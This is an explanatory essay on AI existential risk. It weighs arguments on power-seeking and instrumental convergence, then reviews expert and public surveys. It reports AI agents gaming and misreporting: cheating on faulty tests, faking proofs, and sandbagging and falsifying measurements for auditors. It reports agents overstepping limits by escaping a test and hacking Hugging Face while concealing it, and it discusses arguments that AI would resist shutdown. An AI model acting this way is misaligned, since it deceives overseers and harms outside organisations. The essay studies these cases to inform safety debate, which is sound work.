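The worth of AI successors is an urgent question only if AIs might replace humanity without its consent. Most people who expect this reason that power helps with almost any goal, so a very capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to take power from people. Philosophers were debating this long before there were any AI agents to observe. Now there are many such agents, and news outlets have reported on some that behaved badly.

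### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering and strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.
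2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
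6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so one can multiply their probabilities. Someone who gives each of the six an 80 per cent chance should put the whole at about 26 per cent. (Carlsmith's own figure was about 5 per cent at first and over 10 per cent by May 2022.)

His first two premises have held up well. Businesses already use agents that plan and act with little supervision, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 simulated cyberattacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. The sixth premise depends on how one defines a catastrophe. Carlsmith assumes only that people would not want to lose power to systems that had escaped their control, not that they should keep it for ever. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3, 4 and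 5.

Carlsmith argues that losing control of an AI would differ from other accidents because an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would work against the people who wanted to stop it, and might be cleverer than they were. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Some writers compare our position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while developers choose how to train an AI.

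### What training does to goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think this control is worth very little. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present methods cannot give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend. MIRI makes the same argument in the essay *The Problem*.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to resist being switched off or given a different goal, because of the same ability that makes an AI useful. To finish a long project, an AI has to keep finding ways around obstacles, as Stockfish changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. On this argument, a person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal is also an obstacle. The AI would not need an instinct for self-preservation to resist, because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the AI is still running.

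Developers would then have to get the goal right the first time, but they don't program it directly. They adjust a network until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the finished network what goal it pursues. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes once led people to nourishing food but now lead them to junk food. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might leave it pursuing a goal that was only correlated with helpfulness during training.

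Developers hope to catch misalignment by testing. MIRI answers that you cannot learn whether someone would abuse power by watching him play a board game when he knows you are there. An AI that has no chance of taking over has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Only a test in which the AI really could take over would settle the matter, and if the AI failed, nobody would be able to try again.

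The comparison with evolution is less damning than it sounds, because nobody supervised natural selection, whereas developers can examine a half-trained system, change the training and start again. MIRI accepts that training is much less random than evolution. The point about testing is harder to answer, but its strength depends on how much more capable the first AI that could take over is than the last one that could not. One reader objected in a comment that MIRI's essay relies on a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The reader thought that judging whether a takeover was likely would be much more complicated if researchers first had three years to work with nearly human AIs. Researchers could study real failures in systems too weak to take over, and could ask the AIs to help with alignment, though MIRI thinks it unsound to trust unaligned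 AIs with that job.

### From useful to pursued

Even an AI with a strange goal is dangerous only if it goes after power. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as power and self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers run together three claims of very different strength:

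- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument needs catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that AI systems would be likely to seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks most of the usual reasoning supports only goal realisation, the claim that power would help these systems achieve their goals. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few of the many people who want a pay rise also want to rule the world.

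The argument requires an AI so badly unaligned that it lacks these scruples and would accept disempowering everyone to achieve its goals. Defenders will say that an unaligned AI would lack them, but an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be unaligned and harmless. Thorstad doubts that the standard examples of training gone wrong show that such severe misalignment is likely. In one, an agent rewarded when it could see no unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. These were very simple systems, and a language model can explain what is wrong with both strategies.

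Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the trials. GPT-4o said it would not and gave the right moral reasons.

This is evidence against the old picture of an AI that takes a badly worded request literally. It is much weaker evidence against MIRI's view that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between whether a model can explain what would happen if it did something and whether that knowledge restrains it when it acts. A conversation about cancer tests only whether the model can explain. A model might explain well why one shouldn't damage a computer network, then give the point little weight after hours of trying to get past an obstacle.

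### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would tend to seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, imagines an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward *R*(*s*) in each state *s*. It values rewards less the later they come, multiplying them by γ (a number below 1) for every step it has to wait. If nobody knows what the agent finds rewarding, one can still ask how well placed it is on average:

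Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns what the agent can still affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. "Most" means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other.

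An agent that has been switched off can only stay off. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can settle in any of nine states. If each of the ten outcomes has a different reward, and every assignment of rewards to outcomes is equally likely, shutting down is best one time in ten. Turner and colleagues conclude that most such agents would avoid shutdown, and conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense.

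Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem concerns the wrong thing. An agent with more power, in this sense, is better able to get what it wants, which might be to save the whales. Avoiding shutdown matters to Carlsmith's argument mainly because it would help an AI that was already trying to disempower people.

He also shows that the same counting leads to a silly result. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, the best state is in Dreamland about 91 per cent of the time, so most agents should choose to go there. If that were right, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. It is far more plausible that an intelligent agent would notice that all the dreams are much alike. In that case, the number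 of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, yet the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relies on it.

The deepest objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he was never at much risk of becoming one. His upbringing did not set his values at random, and neither does an AI's training, even if it is far from perfect.

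This seems right, and it also weakens one of MIRI's arguments. MIRI compares an AI's possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose, because most arrangements of the world would leave no room for people. But the number of bad goals doesn't determine which goals training tends to produce, so the case for pessimism has to rest on how training works.

### What survives of instrumental convergence

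In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to an earlier paper by Thorstad and similar criticism by Dmitri Gallow, and tries to defend what is true in the thesis that they will. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, and assigns utilities to the possible outcomes at random to represent complete ignorance of its goals. An agent is more powerful in one position than in another if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome some probability. If position A offers every lottery that position B does and more, no agent can do worse in A than in B, so an agent with random utilities will tend to choose A.

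But many positions cannot be compared in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/4, while each of the rest gets 1/12. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which makes success certain instead of 11/12 likely. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. We can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power avoids this problem.

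The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than having it, and coming very close is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts a lot about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless the AI can expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. The thesis predicts much less about AIs in a world like ours, which has many agents and where even the most powerful cannot hope for near-total control. People who expect one system to leap far ahead of everyone else therefore have more reason to fear instrumental convergence than people who expect many systems of similar strength.

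Tarsney adds that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad shows that the standard arguments do not establish that a wide range of AIs would be likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power. But the case for prevention needs only a probability that is not negligible, and a gap in those arguments is not evidence that the AIs would be harmless. His criticism does mean that the probability has to be based on something else, such as the behaviour of real systems.

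### Cheating that spreads

Many experiments on that behaviour concern reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people grade its work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a session of a commercial AI model. The agents had to solve programming problems and could check their code against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were not allowed to bypass the tests and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was honest if it handed in code that failed the faulty test or if it reported the fault, and it cheated if it wrote code to give the wrong answer that the test required.

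These figures come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |
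| No teammates' work on an earlier problem | 32% |

Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The cheating did not always persist; when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Some agents seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. When Vaid told 68 lone agents only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of them cheated. Of 68 agents who were not told this and saw no teammates' work, four cheated. Those that cheated after being told may have guessed wrongly what the people in charge would tolerate, which is less sinister than pursuing a secret goal. But they still disregarded a plain instruction on very thin evidence that they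 were allowed to.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When agents saw one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. But when the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a single warning. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

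Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents were working on mathematical proofs when one discovered that it could make an unproved conjecture trivial by changing what the theorem's symbols meant. Others found the trick in a shared library of accepted proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. About 24 per cent of the agents checked the fakes, warned the others and filed complaints, but they had no way to stop anyone. If some AIs will report others, people may be able to use AIs to oversee AIs, provided somebody acts on the reports.

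### Models that reason about their own training

Cheating on a programming test is far from what MIRI predicts, which is that AI will defend its goals against its makers, but some models have begun to reason in ways that come closer. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior based on how it will affect later versions, in some cases describing those versions as their future selves. A model that reasoned like this might be protecting goals its developers wanted it to have, but one with bad goals could protect them in the same way.

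Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 by Apollo Research, a safety lab, bear more directly on Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue power and not merely find it useful. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on tests on purpose so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal. It also gave auditors false measurements to avoid trouble with a regulator. It did such things less often than o3, an older OpenAI model, and its behaviour depended heavily on the goals that testers gave it. The tests therefore show that a model with a strong enough goal may deceive people to keep its abilities, but not that ordinary training produces such a goal.

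Results like these are also becoming harder to interpret, because models increasingly think about whether they are in a test. By the end of one kind of training, OpenAI's researchers sometimes struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. OpenAI also describes how a model can correctly work out that it is in an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that the evaluators will reward it for following every instruction, including the dangerous ones it should refuse. That mistake makes the model look worse than it is, but a model that guessed correctly what the evaluators wanted would look better than it is, which is the problem MIRI describes with the board game.

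### Failures that researchers have reduced

In 2025 Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's finding supports MIRI's view that training can instil traits nobody asked for. But Anthropic also found a simple remedy, which was to add one line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable. Its researchers think that models have learned from human writing to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that the added line breaks this association.

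*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a post on the site mbgsec, quotes this explanation and objects that if a cleverly worded prompt is the only fix, there is no fix. That is too harsh, since a simple fix still counts as one. But the added line is meant to stop the cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour, not to stop the cheating itself. Anthropic also had to notice the problem before it could treat it, whereas MIRI fears a system that behaves well on every measure until it no longer has to.

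### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan stresses that the models did the hacking themselves rather than helping people do it. They were taking a test of their hacking ability and broke in to find the answers. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused", according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026).

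More came out over the following weeks. The intrusion had also affected other outside organisations, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In August, OpenAI reported that its agents had also broken into the company's own systems and that some had tried to conceal what they were doing. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) adds that other agents had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that two independent research firms published technical reports on the same day. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

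These events make it very hard to deny that AI agents can do serious things their developers do not want. They also weaken Thorstad's comparison with robbing a bank. He would not rob one, because he cares about more than money, but the agents did the equivalent when they broke into another company for a better test score. Presumably they could have explained why this was wrong if asked. They gained access to other people's computers because it was useful for an unrelated goal, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

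Still, the agents were taking a test that asked them to hack, so hacking the wrong target is less surprising than it would have been if their task had been to book flights. They hacked it to get a set of answers, and no one has reported that they tried to keep any power afterward. FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026) reports that Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion. Oversight, one of the four safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues list, therefore worked at Hugging Face after it had failed at OpenAI.

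It is also unclear how much the agents led one another to misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents probably found the message board where others were sharing their exploits only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the messages may have encouraged misbehaviour that had already begun, and Vaid's figures, which are for agents that rarely cheat alone, may not apply. Reuters also found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped their operators' control, though it identified at least 20 studies of deception, hidden failures and attempts to get round restrictions by such agents.

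### Physical routes to extinction

An AI would have to do much more than break into computers to kill everyone. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published an analysis of three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. According to The Sociable, RAND thought AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do enormous harm if somebody programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

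RAND came closest to ruling out the nuclear route. It concluded that AI could not "at present" cause anyone to use nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* explains that this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision to launch, or if an AI got into those systems without permission. After the events of July, unauthorized access deserves more attention than it may have seemed to in 2025, though a company's servers are a much easier target than a nuclear command.

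ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. AI could transform the design of dangerous germs, but in RAND's scenario people still oversee the attack and carry it out. Killing everyone is also very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places, and something would have to find and kill them. An attack on the climate would presumably need industry on a huge scale and enough time that people would notice the warming.

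RAND's analysis showed that to cause human extinction, an AI would need either a lot of human help or machines that could replace the humans. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The analysis did not show that extinction is impossible, and Vermeer, who thinks it would be extremely hard to bring about, still wants stronger safety measures. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon have nobody to run its power stations. The danger should therefore grow as companies and armies hand physical work over to machines, and a patient AI would have a reason to wait for that.

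MIRI would reply that RAND examined only the methods people can already imagine, and that an eleventh-century general could not have guessed how a modern army would beat him. MIRI expects a superintelligence to build tiny self-copying machines or engineered microbes, and thinks even the waste heat from its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. It concedes that thinking ten thousand times faster would not make technology advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But it thinks careful planning and simulation would remove much of the delay, as they do for builders of space probes. MIRI may be right, but its argument depends entirely on how far ahead of us the AI would be, and no study of existing weapons can confirm or refute it.

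People might also help willingly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who had it is a more basic problem than rogue AI, and that people dismiss the danger from superintelligence because they find a rogue AI implausible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about an apocalypse and made enough nerve gas, by one historian's account, to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. Groups like that have mostly lacked competence, which an obedient superintelligence could supply. Nielsen expects that some developers would build systems without safeguards and that others would remove them, so aligning any one AI would not be enough. His argument does not depend on whether AIs would seek power, but it does assume that there are cheap ways to destroy civilisation which people could not defend against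 even with AI's help.

Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI would permanently disempower humanity, could be true without anyone dying. Keeping people alive while holding power permanently might be easier for an AI than hunting down the last 800,000 people, but it would have to defeat every later attempt to remove it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face failed to defeat the first such attempt. Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would do better, because a fair test would have to give it a real chance of succeeding. For now, the claim that misbehaviour would lead to permanent disempowerment rests on arguments about how capable such a system would be, how suddenly it would arrive and how much control over the world people would already have given it.

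## Surveys of experts and the public

No experiment can measure the probability that superintelligence will end humanity, so people who want an estimate usually ask experts. Pollsters have also asked members of the public how worried they are, and psychologists have tested how people compare extinction with lesser disasters.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, and it published the results in September 2026. About a tenth of those it contacted took part. Most respondents were academics with no ties to a company, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Over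 half put it at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent said that AI safety research should have a higher priority. A Czech news article, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median probability of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, from 1,489 replies.

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records individual estimates ranging from practically zero to 99.9 per cent, the latter from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Even people with similar expertise disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 50 per cent, while LeCun says he isn't worried.

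When AI Impacts asked the same question in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median has since doubled, but because most people answer in round numbers, it can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few change their minds. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who ran the 2023 survey with several others, report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

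Among researchers surveyed in 2023 who thought bad outcomes likelier than good ones, 59 per cent still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effects to be good.

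In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results for two scenarios. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. In the rapid case, the median expert attributes to AI about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe of this scale from any cause this century.

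The two surveys asked about different things, so their shared figure of 10 per cent does not show that they agree. The panel's question was about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, a much lower bar than extinction, so the panel must think extinction less likely than its figures suggest. AI Impacts set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave the estimate that drew the most attention in 2026. In September he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes his "within the next decade" to "this decade",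 which would shorten the period to only a few years.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Expressed as a constant annual risk, Hubinger's minimum is about 1 per cent and Williams's figure is about 33 per cent. Williams's condition explains some of that gap, but surely not all of it.

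Most experts also do not name extinction first when they have to choose among dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, and even the top two were far from a consensus. An expert could worry most about cyberattacks before 2030 and still think extinction the worst danger of the century.

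### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, whereas people trust weather forecasters because they have made thousands of forecasts that anyone can check. Knowing how to train a neural network also does not make someone good at predicting what governments and armies will do with it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that any estimate should start from humanity's past extinction rate, which is zero. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker than it seems, because a long record of surviving other dangers is little evidence of how dangerous a machine that nobody has built yet would be.

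Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate is hard to falsify. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove him wrong, because a risk of a little over 10 per cent makes survival the more likely result, and nobody would be left to check the estimate if humanity died out.

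Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. Whose forecasts prove closer will be some guide to whose judgement to trust, but skill at predicting power grid failures might not carry over to predicting an AI takeover.

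The answers also depend on the wording in ways they shouldn't. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the version that allowed any cause involving AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Presumably the words "inability to control" brought to mind a particular story that the general question did not.

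Readers can also misunderstand what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the same panel, originally reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario, and it corrected the wording after critics objected. Multiplying the 23 per cent by the panel's 10 per cent risk in the rapid scenario would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

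Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the talks was around 50 per cent, on a question adapted from one that had given 5 per cent among AI researchers. The organisers list other possible reasons for the difference, including two more years of AI progress, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. The estimates from inside the companies have the same problem, because people who take jobs in AI safety tend to be already worried. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says at least 10 per cent, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems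 despite safety risk*. He also says he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the danger.

AI Impacts did much better by inviting thousands of researchers on the basis of their publications, but nine out of ten did not reply. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of bias in the 2023 survey, and Katja Grace has defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Such checks can compare respondents with non-respondents on traits such as seniority and country, but they can't establish what the non-respondents think about extinction. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up half of the respondents even if they were only about a third of those invited.

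Repeated estimates of about 10 per cent add little support for that figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got an answer of about 10 per cent. He warns that these are not independent judgements, since the models have probably absorbed the published surveys. People read the surveys too, so a researcher who has never thought hard about the question may know that 10 per cent is a respectable answer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, yet people inside an AI company can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

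A more cynical complaint is that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or to get rivals regulated out of business. Alexander answers that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, and that Dario Amodei was discussing the subject in 2013, years before he founded Anthropic. This is convincing evidence that the people giving these warnings are sincere, but their estimates of the risk could still be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. About half of Americans think that AI leaders who give such warnings mean them, and 26 per cent think the warnings are marketing.

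### Acting on a rough number

A government that lets AI development continue because nobody can calculate the danger is acting as if the danger were small. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions and urgent research are justified without a precise estimate, if there is even a 1 per cent chance that within a decade people will develop a technology that humanity might not survive.

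How much precaution is justified does depend on the number, but only roughly. Suppose that the American government has two options. It can impose strict testing and oversight, which would cost $300 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. Or it can join a long international halt, which would cost the country $20 trillion in lost growth and remove half of the risk. It counts only the 330 million Americans now alive and values each life at $7 million, as Shulman and Thornley did in their cautious estimate. If the risk is 1 per cent, oversight is worth

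330 million × $7 million × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ $2.3 trillion.

The table gives the benefit minus the cost for three levels of risk.

| Risk that AI kills everyone | Testing and oversight | Long halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$0.07 trillion | −$19 trillion | Neither |
| 1% | +$2 trillion | −$8 trillion | Oversight |
| 10% | +$23 trillion | +$96 trillion | Halt |

The choice changes at a risk of about 0.13 per cent and again at about 2.1 per cent. It is the same at 10 per cent as at 50 per cent, so Hubinger and Irving would make the same decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts might decide differently, because they put the risk this century at 2 per cent in the slow case and 10 per cent in the rapid one, and they were considering a less deadly event.

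The largest sums should not be taken literally. At a risk of 10 per cent, the benefit of the halt comes to $350,000 for every American, and few could pay that, whatever they would pay for a tiny improvement in their safety. The halt itself would cost about $60,000 each, which is still a lot. A more serious weakness is that the surveys provide estimates only of the risk. Nobody asked the 1,580 researchers how much a halt would reduce it. If a halt removed a fifth of the risk instead of half, it would beat oversight only when the risk was above 8.5 per cent.

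### The American polls of September 2026

Several polling firms questioned Americans in September 2026, soon after a resignation at Anthropic put AI extinction in the headlines. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Some 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's.

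Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The word "potentially" makes it easy to say yes, since even a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

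Questions about whether extinction is likely get lower figures, though these vary a lot too. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But in a poll from May and June 2026, only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Opinion probably didn't change that much between the polls. They questioned different groups, and "somewhat likely" may have attracted people who only meant that it could happen.

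Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing it on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. A respondent who is alarmed about human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists with engineered germs, whom better alignment might do little to stop.

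The questions about what to do also produced very different majorities. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos online survey of 1,277 adults, conducted in the four days to 20 September. That month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
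| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
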